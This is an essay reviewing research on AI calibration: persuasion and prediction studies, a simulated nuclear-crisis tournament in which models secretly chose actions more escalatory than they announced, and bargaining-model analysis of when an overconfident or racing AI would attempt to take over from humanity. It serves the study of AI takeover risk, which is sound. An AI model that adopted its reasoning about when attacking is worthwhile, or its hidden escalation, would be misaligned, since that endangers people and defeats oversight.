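AI systems are now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

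In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

This is strong evidence of skill, and it matches McCluskey's forecast that AI would do well at influencing opinion. It isn't evidence about calibration, because a model that expected to shift opinions by 30 points and shifted them by 13 would still have beaten the debaters. No published study seems to have scored models' forecasts of their own results in persuasion or negotiation. The debate experiment collected such forecasts but had no reliable verdicts to score them against. In the persuasion experiments, outcomes were measured precisely, but apparently no forecasts were collected. Researchers could fill this gap with little extra work by having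 the model state, before each conversation, its chance of moving the person by at least ten points.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. A model that had learned its chances from its record in unrestricted chats would overrate itself under those limits.

The other problem is that persuasion can fade. Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A forecaster trained on ratings taken straight after the conversation might be perfectly calibrated about those ratings and still overestimate the lasting effect nearly sevenfold. Even persuasion, McCluskey's easy case, is therefore only partly easy to test, because immediate ratings are easy to collect but someone trying to win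 an election or keep a government's support needs the effect to last.

### Predicting what people will do

To judge its chances with people, a system must predict how they will respond, and language models are often good at this. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. The paper also mentions weaknesses in areas involving gender, ethnicity and social norms.

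Getting the direction and order of effects right is closer to discrimination than to calibration, and models have been worse at predicting the size of effects. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on human behaviour, using data from 78 social science experiments and other sources. They report that its errors in estimating effect sizes were 82% to 94% lower than those of leading general-purpose models. Size matters in negotiation because someone who knows only that a threat will make people more compliant can't tell whether it will work.

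Training on past behaviour can help models predict behaviour in new situations, which counts against McCluskey's doubts. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on responses from 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. In studies that the best model had never seen, its predicted spread of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before this training. This measures a form of calibration, because it compares the predicted share of people giving each answer with the actual share. But the participants were answering researchers' questions and had no reason to outwit the model.

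Some errors may come from a mistaken idea of how people decide. Ryan Liu and others argued in 2024 that language models assume people are more rational than they are. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted that people would choose the option with the highest average payoff more consistently than people did in a large set of real choices. Those models are now old, and later ones trained on human choices may have much less of this bias.

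The bias would matter for threats and offers. A system that expected a government to yield whenever resistance would do it more harm than surrender would overrate its chances against people who care about fairness or pride. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a similar problem in a trading game. Human players seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness, while agents programmed to maximize their gains often had their offers rejected. But the same bias could also make a system underrate its chances. If it planned to deceive people, for example, it might expect them to see through a trick that would work.

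### A shop run by a chatbot

Deployments with real customers are less artificial than these experiments. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts and it sold some goods below cost.

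The losses could as easily come from a lack of business sense as from overconfidence. If the model had given itself a 20% chance of making a profit, a loss would have been the most likely result and no evidence against its calibration. The same loss after a 95% forecast would be some evidence of overconfidence. Without a probability recorded in advance, the shop's accounts don't show which case applies. Asking the model afterwards how confident it had been wouldn't help much, because it would already know the outcome.

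A shop would be a good place to collect the missing forecasts, since it involves many small dealings with clear results. Before each one, the model could state the chance that a customer would accept its price, that an item would sell within a week, or that the model itself would refuse a discount request. A few hundred such forecasts would be enough to estimate its calibration in that shop reasonably well. Some could cover its first encounter with each new kind of request, before it had any results to learn from.

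## How well do people and AI systems judge their chances in war?

A general may command in only one war, or none, while a shop can score hundreds of forecasts in a few weeks. The next war will also have a different enemy, terrain and technology. Both sides hide or exaggerate their strength, and change their methods once the fighting starts. Few forecasts about war are available to score, either. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, points out that officials seldom put numbers on their judgments and that the most important judgments are often secret.

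Researchers therefore study substitutes for war. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), subject experts and skilled forecasters met in three workshops and estimated the chance of escalation in hypothetical crises. Nobody can score those estimates, but the organizers used the disagreement between them as a rough guide to the uncertainty. Disagreement puts a minimum on the error, because if two people give the same scenario 10% and 50%, at least one of them is 20 points or more from the true chance. Agreement is less informative, because people who have read the same histories can make the same mistake.

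Predictions about wargames can be checked against the results. In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported an experiment in which players predicted, before the game began, how they would rank against the others. The players were overconfident on average, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. The experiment doesn't prove that overconfidence caused the attacks, since someone who enjoys fighting might also expect to be good at it. Overconfidence sometimes helps in negotiation, and *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study that simulates conflict between many simple agents, reports that it can also be an advantage in war.

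### What national security officials think they know

Friedman, who teaches government at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each was attending one of four advanced military education programmes, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part. The officials read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

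Only 57% of the statements that officials thought 90% likely to be true were true, while 32% of those they thought 10% likely were true. Officials who claimed complete certainty were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was .280, worse than the .250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They did know something, because they gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them. 96% of them would have scored better if they had moved every answer closer to 50%.

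Because of the hard-easy effect, the size of these gaps depends partly on how hard the chosen questions were. Comparing officials with the public on the same questions avoids this problem. When 775 people recruited online took one of the officials' surveys, they were about as overconfident as the officials. Any extra knowledge the officials had must therefore have raised their confidence about as much as it raised their accuracy.

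Friedman also tested officials in a way that didn't require knowing the correct answers. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average estimates should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%, so officials leaned towards whichever possibility the question named. A leader who asks whether the enemy will surrender may therefore get a more hopeful estimate than one who asks whether the enemy will hold out.

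A random subset of officials first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their Brier scores averaged .274, compared with .291 for the others (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from more cautious answers, and even the warned officials would have scored better by always answering 50%.

These were quick survey answers, and careful analysis may be better. The Canadian intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored, which colleagues and managers had reviewed, were underconfident. Friedman also describes Nicholas Miller's study of 199 American intelligence judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were overconfident at first but later improved. Leaders, however, don't always wait for careful analysis. In Friedman's example, senior members of the Bush administration chose to invade Iraq on the intuitive assumption that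 the country would be easy to stabilize.

The officials were even more overconfident about future events than about current facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. The survey measured what officials knew about the world, not how they rated their own plans. It is good evidence that a career in national security doesn't by itself produce calibrated intuitions, but weaker evidence of how much a government will overrate its chances in a particular war.

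### When both sides expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that wars tend to begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war destroys things both sides want, two countries that agree on each side's chance of winning can both do better by negotiating a division of the stakes that reflects those chances than by fighting.

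Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), sets out a simple version of this model. Two sides dispute a pot worth 1. War destroys a share *d* of it, and the winner takes the rest. If one side puts its own chance of winning at *a*, it won't accept less than *a*(1 − *d*), and if the other puts its chance at *b*, it won't accept less than *b*(1 − *d*). No division satisfies both when

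(a + b)(1 − d) > 1.

If the two sides agree about the odds, *a* + *b* is 1 and a peaceful deal always exists. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, they can't make a deal once their estimates add up to more than 125%. They could still settle if each put its chances at 60%, but not at 65%. The language models in the debate experiment ended with an average estimate of 83%. Two countries that confident would prefer to fight unless war destroyed about 40% of the pot or more.

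Overconfidence on one side is enough. If one country correctly puts its chance at 50% and the other claims 90%, the total is 140%.

Fearon argued that rational leaders can disagree like this because each side has private information about its forces and resolve. Each side also has a reason to lie about both, since a country that seems stronger gets a better deal.

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected in 2007 that this doesn't explain why rational leaders would fight, because an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength. Suppose each of two countries has a secret strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the stronger one wins. War destroys a fifth of the prize, and either country can insist on an even split instead. A country with a strength of 0.7 would beat 70% of possible opponents, so war seems to be worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize, which is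 more than the half it would get from a split. By the same calculation, every country with a strength above 0.625 would choose to fight.

But the choice matters only if the opponent also wants to fight, and that opponent must also be above 0.625. A country at 0.7 would beat only a fifth of those opponents, so it should take the split. Only countries above about 0.86 would still want to fight. They should reason the same way about each other, which raises the threshold to about 0.95, then higher, until no country fights.

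Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that the result depends on assuming either side can insist on peace. In a real crisis, a country can't secure peace alone, because its enemy may attack anyway or demand more than the country will give. When one side has to guess how much it can demand, rational optimism can still lead to war.

Even where Fey and Ramsay's conditions hold, leaders have to draw the inference, which isn't easy. Language models didn't seem to draw it in the debate experiment. They barely lowered their bets when they saw that a copy of themselves was also confident of winning.

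### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, the models first assessed the situation and rated their own ability to forecast, to judge an opponent's honesty and to reason about their own thinking. They then predicted the opponent's next move and rated their confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, they announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing.

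The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. All-out conventional war was 100, and a limited nuclear strike was 450. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others could run for up to 40 turns.

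The table shows how well each model predicted its opponents' moves and how often it beat the other two models. A positive bias means opponents acted more aggressively than the model predicted.

| Model | Average error (points) | Bias (points) | Predictions at least 200 points too low | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
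| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint from its opponents than they showed, an error that could lead a real government to overrate its chances. Gemini tended to expect too little restraint. Claude's bias was close to zero, but only because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. When it underestimated an opponent, it did so by 172 points on average.

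A model's average error tends to be smaller when its games stay conventional. Everything from a diplomatic protest to total conventional war fits within 100 points on Payne's scale, so even a bad prediction in that range produces a small error. Of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 predictions, 80 came from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went beyond talking about nuclear weapons. The models also faced different opponents. Claude was predicting GPT-5.2, which was usually restrained, while GPT-5.2 was predicting Claude, which often did more than it had announced.

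The simulation included random accidents that replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. These happened 46 times, or in about 7% of all moves. Payne seems to have scored the predictions against what happened, not what the opponent intended. If so, accidents rather than poor judgment could account for a fair share of the predictions that were at least 200 points too low.

### Did the models know how good their forecasts were?

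Payne collected the data needed to test this, but he doesn't report how accurate the models were at each level of confidence, or whether those that rated themselves as better forecasters were more accurate. He has published the full results online, so others could work this out. The confidence ratings were high, medium and low rather than probabilities, so they couldn't show whether a model was overconfident by 10 percentage points or 30, but they could show whether its more confident forecasts were right more often.

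The evidence so far consists of quotations from the models. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could "calibrate uncertainty" but hadn't used this to make better predictions, and Payne considers its self-assessments accurate. That remark is too vague to score and would seem perceptive after almost any mistake. Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. It didn't visibly become more careful after describing a weakness, much like the models that read their own scores in Wang's experiments.

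*Shall We Play a Game?*, a King's College London essay about the tournament, reports that Gemini "confidently predicted" that GPT-5.2 would stay passive just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Payne describes a similar case in which Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. Even a calibrated forecaster has some failures like these, and Payne picked them because they were dramatic.

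### Winning one kind of war and losing another

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games but lost all three of their games with deadlines. If each model had estimated its chances in deadline games from its open-ended record alone, Claude would have expected to win every time and GPT-5.2 would have expected to lose every time. Claude won a third of all its deadline games, so it would have been 67 percentage points overconfident. GPT-5.2 won three quarters of its deadline games, so it would have been 75 percentage points underconfident.

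A sensible forecaster would not claim certainty after six games. The more careful rule in Dawid's example about rain adds one to the successes and two to the attempts. It gives Claude a 7 in 8 chance and GPT-5.2 a 1 in 6 chance, but those estimates would still have been wrong by 54 and 58 percentage points. A record from one type of war was a poor guide to another, even with the same opponents, weapons and rules of combat. This supports McCluskey's worry that success in one setting won't calibrate a system in the next, but not the idea that the error will always be overconfidence.

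These estimates are hypothetical, because Payne asked the models to predict the next move, not who would win. The samples are also tiny. If deadlines made no difference, reversals as large as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two reversals aren't independent, since they partly come from the same games. Payne also acknowledges that the deadline scenarios differed in other ways. In one, the models' government faced destruction, and in another, whoever struck first would probably survive.

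GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Its opponents had seen it act with restraint for many turns and predicted that it would continue. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out, and that this habit might hide preparations for a real attack, but still predicted something milder than the attack that followed.

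Claude's opponents faced a similar problem. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once it chose nuclear-level actions, it usually went further than it had announced. The other models had a record of recent turns that showed this, but Payne found that they didn't adapt.

### Is an aggressive system overconfident?

A perfectly calibrated system could start a war it expected to lose, so aggression isn't necessarily a sign of overconfidence. Near the end of one deadline game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that using a nuclear weapon was extremely dangerous, but that otherwise it was certain to lose. In the bargaining model, if war destroys a fifth of the pot, a side that expects only a tenth of the pot from peace should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 12.5%.

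For the same reason, neither the frequency of attacks nor the failure of threats can replace forecasts as a measure of calibration. Only 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats in the tournament led the opponent to de-escalate in the next turn. A model that predicted its threats would usually work would have been badly overconfident, but one that gave them a one-in-four chance might still have made them, since a threat has little downside.

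In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were strongly affected by changes in how the scenario was presented, and failed to represent meaningful differences in the characters of the people involved. Those models are long out of date, but the effect of presentation resembles the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether newer models have become more like the experts.

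### What simulated wars can show about real ones

Researchers can run a simulated war thousands of times, which removes one of the main obstacles to measuring calibration. A model could state its chance of winning before every game, and a few hundred games would reveal even modest overconfidence. Developers could then hold back one type of scenario and check whether calibration carried over to it. Payne's 21 games are too few for this, but the only change his design would need is a question asking the model for its chance of winning.

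However, the results would be about the simulation. The rules of Payne's game give territory to the player that escalates further, so models that escalate should do well whether or not the same policy would work against a real government. Losing also has no consequences for the players, and Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

The opponents also differed from real governments, which sometimes concede. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. A system that learned its odds from games like these could underestimate how often threats work on people, because no threat in its training would have produced a concession. If it learned from opponents that conceded to threats more readily than people do, it would overestimate how often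 they work. It could make either error even if it were perfectly calibrated in the simulator.

Simulations can show that a model's calibration is fragile more convincingly than they can show that it is robust. If a model's forecasts fail when researchers add a deadline to an artificial war, there is little reason to trust them in a real war, which would differ from the simulation in many more ways. Good calibration across every simulated scenario would be weaker evidence about how the model would do in a real war, since a real enemy can do things the designers left out. The three models in the tournament are no longer among the strongest, and newer ones might be better calibrated when the scenario changes.

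### Could uncertainty about AI start a war?

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining model to a war between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly comparable to ours. His argument wouldn't apply to an AI so strong that it had no need to bargain.

He argues that such a war would be unusually hard to forecast. There has never been one, so neither side has a record to learn from. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's benchmark scores into a chance of victory. The fighting might be over data and computer networks instead of territory. Biological weapons wouldn't harm software, and the AI might make decisions far faster than its opponents. It might also behave unexpectedly in conditions its developers hadn't tested.

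Goldstein considers the reply that uncertainty is different from disagreement. If neither side has any idea who would win, both might put their own chances at 50%, which would leave room for a peaceful deal. War becomes likely only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to much more than 100%.

Goldstein answers that people and AI systems may interpret the same evidence in very different ways. The resulting disagreement would not necessarily be dangerous, because both sides might be too pessimistic. Suppose the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to 100% on average, and the total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points. If war would destroy a fifth of what the sides are fighting over, the total would exceed the critical 125% about 11% of the time. If each side were also overconfident by 10 points, that would rise to about 40%.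 Differences in reasoning can cause a war by themselves, but even ordinary overconfidence makes them much more dangerous.

He expects people to supply some of that overconfidence. Many doubt that an AI could ever become an independent agent, and they might assume that it could never resist them. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his assumption that both sides mostly act rationally. It also attributes the error to people, whereas McCluskey worries about errors by the AI. In the bargaining model, it doesn't matter which side is wrong.

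Goldstein adds that both sides would have reasons to bluff, and that a bluff is more believable when neither side can measure the other's strength. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* makes a similar argument about rival countries. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not what algorithms it runs, especially if companies keep their best models to themselves. Spies could uncover some of this information.

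*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* is sceptical that better forecasting would promote peace, because a country that wants a better deal has a reason to make itself hard to predict. The paper does note that countries with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with heavy casualties. This is weak evidence that information promotes peace. Countries with satellites may also differ from others in ways that make such disputes less likely.

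Even perfect calibration on both sides wouldn't guarantee peace. Goldstein's other main concern is that AI systems will grow stronger, so people can't trust them to keep a bargain made while they were weak. Suppose people would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance in later years, and both sides know it. Each year for six years, the two sides divide a pot worth 1, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 6 = 3.36 to people. A peaceful deal could give them at most the whole pot this year and 0.36 in each of the next five, because after this year the AI could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year by fighting. That adds up to 2.8, so people would do better to attack at once.

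Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities more carefully, which would help both people and AI systems estimate their chances. Payne's games suggest that capabilities are only part of what they would need to know. The models received a summary of both sides' military strength every turn, and GPT-5.2 lost in the open-ended games despite having the stronger nuclear force. In the deadline games, its opponents could see its weapons but misjudged its willingness to use them, which they couldn't have learned by measuring its strength.

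## Would an early system act on a mistaken estimate or correct it first?

In the bargaining model, an overestimate on either side can start a war. In McCluskey's scenario, the AI makes the overestimate. His argument requires only that AI systems' estimates of themselves vary widely, even if the systems aren't overconfident on average. Some system that wrongly expects to win may then attack before any system exists that could win.

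McCluskey's *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* addresses the objection that an AI couldn't conquer the world because it would depend on people for electricity and semiconductors. Even if the objection is correct, an AI that overlooks this dependence might still try. In his scenario, either people shut the attacker down or it stops working because it can't maintain its own technology. The attempt serves as a "fire alarm" at best and leaves Earth lifeless at worst. In between, he imagines a century's setback to progress, or so many human deaths that another primate species builds the next AGI.

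His figure of over 10% is a gut reaction, and it depends on his assumptions about the pace of AI progress and the number of competing systems. He calls those assumptions "moderately likely", with a question mark. If they had an even chance of holding, they would contribute only a little over 5% to the overall probability. He also relies on "mildly pessimistic assumptions" about what the leading systems want, since a system with no wish to rule the world won't attack, no matter how good it thinks its chances are.

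ChaosGPT was a chatbot-based agent from 2023 whose creator told it to destroy humanity, and it made no progress. One reader cited it and asked what would count as a serious attempt. Hopeless attempts will probably always come first, and most of them won't matter. The dangerous period is when systems are strong enough to do great damage but too weak to win.

### Three related curses

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse. Suppose three projects are all worth nothing, and someone estimates the value of each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the three will average about 0.85, so whoever picks the project with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than its estimate.

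Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when several people with the same good intentions can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each acts on their own judgment, the approval of the most optimistic person is enough for the step to happen, so it happens too often. McCluskey's systems have different goals, but any one of them can likewise start a war without the others' consent.

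In 2015 the political scientist Dan Altman applied similar reasoning to war and called the result the strategist's curse. Leaders consider many possible wars and plans of attack, and they are most likely to choose the ones whose prospects they have overrated. States can therefore be too optimistic about the wars they enter even if they judge plans correctly on average. This can happen with only one decision-maker, so it could affect a single AI system that compares thousands of plans.

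### A worked example

Suppose each system has a true 10% chance of success and attacks if it estimates that chance at 50% or more. We can measure errors in the estimates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 10% chance has log-odds of about −2.2. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, an upward error of one standard deviation turns the true 10% into an estimate of 23%, and a downward error of the same size turns it into 4%.

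To attack, a system must overestimate its log-odds by at least 2.2, which happens 1.4% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* systems attacks is

1 − (1 − 0.014)ⁿ.

An error that would be rare in any one system becomes almost certain to occur in at least one when there are many systems. The chance is 6.8% with five systems, 51% with 50, and 99.9% with 500.

On average, these 500 systems estimate their chances at about 13%, only 3 points above the truth. But the systems that attack estimate theirs at about 58% on average, which is 48 points too high. A developer who measured overconfidence across all 500 would see only the 3-point gap and might reasonably think that nothing was wrong.

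If the standard deviation of the errors is 0.5 instead of 1, the chance of an attack by any of the 500 systems falls from 99.9% to 0.3%. Halving the errors reduces this chance far more than cutting the number of systems from 500 to five.

That comparison holds the true chance of success at 10%, but AI systems are getting stronger. Suppose all the systems improve together, each keeping the same error, until one of them estimates its chance at 50% and attacks. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the median true chance at the first attack would be 24% with five systems, 10% with 50, and 5% with 500. Halving the errors would raise these figures to 36%, 25% and 18%. Better estimates delay the first attack and improve its odds, but the first attacker is still usually wrong to expect to win.

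This gives McCluskey's argument some support, provided that capability rises gradually. If the true chance jumped from one in a thousand to 90% in a single step, there would be almost no time for a mistaken attack. At one in a thousand, an error large enough to prompt an attack would be extremely rare, even among 500 systems.

### When the systems make the same mistake

AI systems' errors are unlikely to be independent. Developers train their systems on much of the same text with similar methods, and thousands of copies of one model may run at once. In the coding experiments, models from three companies usually agreed before they started work and were usually wrong together.

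The table shows the chance that at least one system attacks when all the systems share part of their error. The true chance of success is again 10%. "Half shared" means that the shared part accounts for half the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

| Errors | 5 systems | 50 systems | 500 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.5, independent | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Standard deviation 1, independent | 6.8% | 51% | 99.9% |
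| Standard deviation 1, half shared | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| Standard deviation 1, nine tenths shared | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Standard deviation 1, fully shared | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

If the systems share all their errors, 500 of them are no more likely to produce an attack than one. The number of developers or training methods may therefore be a better guide to the risk of an attack than the number of systems. The number of leading developers is closer to five than to 500.

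Sharing also has a disadvantage, because when the common error is large and upward, many systems overrate themselves at once and there are fewer cautious ones to contradict them. A lasting bias would be worse still. If every system overestimated its log-odds by 1, in addition to independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the typical estimate would be 23%. That is 13 points too high, but the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments were overconfident by much more. Each system's chance of attacking would rise from 1.4% to 12%, and the chance that at least one of five attacked would be 46%. A few systems with a moderate shared bias can therefore be as likely to produce an attack as a large population of unbiased ones.

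Because of the optimizer's curse, a few systems that each consider many plans can also run the same risk as many systems that each consider one. If one system considers 50 plans, each with a true 10% chance of success and an independent error in its estimate, it has a 51% chance of finding a plan that seems at least as likely to work as to fail. That is the same chance as for 50 systems with one plan each. One system's errors will overlap, because its plans rest on the same beliefs about its opponents, but a system that keeps revising its plans still gets more chances to make a convincing mistake.

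### Attacking at poor odds

A system might also attack knowing it will probably lose. McCluskey argues that competition could push an AI to act before others with different values make similar attempts. A LessWrong commenter added that this pressure could lead even a system that isn't overconfident to attack.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance this year and would have a 60% chance next year, but each of *k* rivals has an independent 20% chance of taking control in the meantime. If the system regards its own failure and a rival's victory as equally bad, waiting gives it a chance of

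0.6 × 0.8ᵏ.

With five rivals this is about 20%, so the system should wait. With ten it is about 6%, so a perfectly calibrated system would attack now with a 10% chance of success.

Whether rivals create this much pressure depends on how likely they are to take control. If the ten rivals resemble the systems in the worked example, each has a 1.4% chance of attacking and a 10% chance of succeeding if it does. The chance that any of them takes control is then about 1.4%, and waiting is worth 59%. The race justifies an early attack only if rivals are both willing to attack and much more capable than the system itself, or if the system believes they are.

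Overestimating rivals is therefore another way to attack too soon. A single false belief could make an AI overestimate both its rivals and itself. An AI that believed Yudkowsky's claims about molecular machines, for example, would overrate its own chances and also fear that a competitor would build the machines first.

Another reader doubted that a system with an IQ of 200 would make a large error in assessing itself, and thought a taste for risk was the more likely cause. On this view, capable systems would differ less in their estimates of success than in how much they stood to lose if someone else took over. Both kinds of variation contribute to the selection effect. If systems also vary in the odds they will accept, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds around the 50% threshold, each system's chance of attacking rises from 1.4% to 6%, and the chance that at least one of five attacks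 becomes 27%. A typical attacker would then be overconfident by roughly 20 points, and would attack even though it put its own chance of success at only about 30%.

A commenter suggested that early systems might restrain themselves in the hope that whichever AI eventually won would reward them by honouring their values. They would not need to communicate, because each would reason that similar systems reason alike. The reply was that such cooperation would be harder to develop than good calibration, and so is unlikely to appear first. That seems right, since a system would have to predict how a successor that nobody has built would behave, which is itself a novel interaction.

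### Do training and markets remove the overconfident?

The reader who doubted that the error could be so large also expected the selection effect to be weak, because training would remove systems that lost money on the stock market. Even if calibration carried over from trading to war, selecting systems by their results can favour overconfidence in the short run.

If a trader makes a series of even-money bets that each have a 60% chance of winning, staking 20% of their wealth each time makes it grow fastest in the long run. A trader who wrongly puts the chance of winning at 90% will stake 80% by the same rule. After ten bets, a calibrated trader who won them all would have 6.2 times the starting sum. An overconfident trader would have about 40 times the starting sum after winning nine, and 357 times after winning all ten.

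The overconfident trader has a 4.6% chance of winning at least nine bets. Among 100 such traders, four or five should end up richer than any calibrated trader could, while most of the rest are almost broke. Over hundreds of bets, nearly all the overconfident traders would be ruined. But a developer who ran a short contest and kept the system with the most money would probably choose an overconfident one.

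Developers can avoid this by testing for longer, limiting the stakes, or scoring the forecasts as well as the profits. Markets are a poor comparison for takeover attempts, however. Overconfident traders eventually lose money, but a system's estimate of whether a takeover would succeed is tested only if it attacks, and the first attack may do the damage.

### Would a capable system notice?

*Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, argues that overconfidence in early, transformative AI systems is a neglected and potentially existential problem. Even an AI that doesn't seek power could pose this danger. People might ask an early system to help build a far more capable successor, and the system might sincerely overrate its ability to make the successor safe. It might also design new institutions that look sound but turn out disastrously. Tools that inspect a model's internal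 workings might not reveal the problem, because the model wouldn't know it was overconfident.

When Hua reported the result, 20 readers had voted on whether they agreed with the post, and the net score was −2. The sharpest critic, whom another participant calls JG, replied that a dangerous agent would notice its own overconfidence after a few bad experiences and work out how to correct it. A system must succeed at many difficult tasks to endanger the world, and JG finds it surprising that it would do so while making the same simple mistake throughout. He considers correction "basically free" because the system can form an estimate as usual and then lower it.

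He adds that overconfidence should hinder the research needed to build a superintelligence, because an overconfident system would keep pursuing approaches that don't work. Another commenter argued similarly that overconfident systems are less capable in conflict because they start plans that are disastrous for themselves. That commenter expects the first takeover attempts by misaligned systems to fail partway through and serve as warnings. This prediction matches McCluskey's about who moves first, but falls at the milder end of his range of outcomes.

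A third commenter argued that calibration has an advantage over good values, because real-world results can correct a false estimate but nothing comparable corrects a bad goal. Almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to want accurate estimates. This is a good reason to expect overconfidence to shrink eventually, but the correction may not come before the first irreversible decision.

Hua answered that developers don't always make even obvious repairs, citing xAI's Grok chatbot, which had claimed to worship Hitler. He added that training might produce overconfidence, because reinforcement learning often rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the careless ones, so a model may learn that its actions are always right. JG replied that today's language models mostly can't keep learning from experience after training, and that he expects dangerous systems to be able to.

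Current evidence supports Hua's view of existing models, since some stayed overconfident after a run of contracts they could learn from, and others did not use their own scores. It is weaker evidence against JG, because he is talking about more capable systems. If a system learned from repeated failures as well as a person does, it should be able to correct a general tendency to overrate itself, at least on the tasks it had failed.

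### Three places where correction may fail

The participant FS accepted that early systems would notice their overconfidence, but doubted that they could fix it without making their other abilities worse. He observed that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, and thought that working on other things is often more useful. JG denied that this trade-off exists. He seems right about stated probabilities, which a system could lower without getting worse at writing code. But confidence may also affect how long a system keeps trying, so training that reduced confidence could also reduce persistence.

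FS then described how a system could correct itself in one field, such as predicting laboratory results from patients' symptoms. It would collect past cases, test its predictions on them, look for consistent errors, and build a model that corrected its raw estimates. He expects the first dangerous systems to remain worse than people in three kinds of case.

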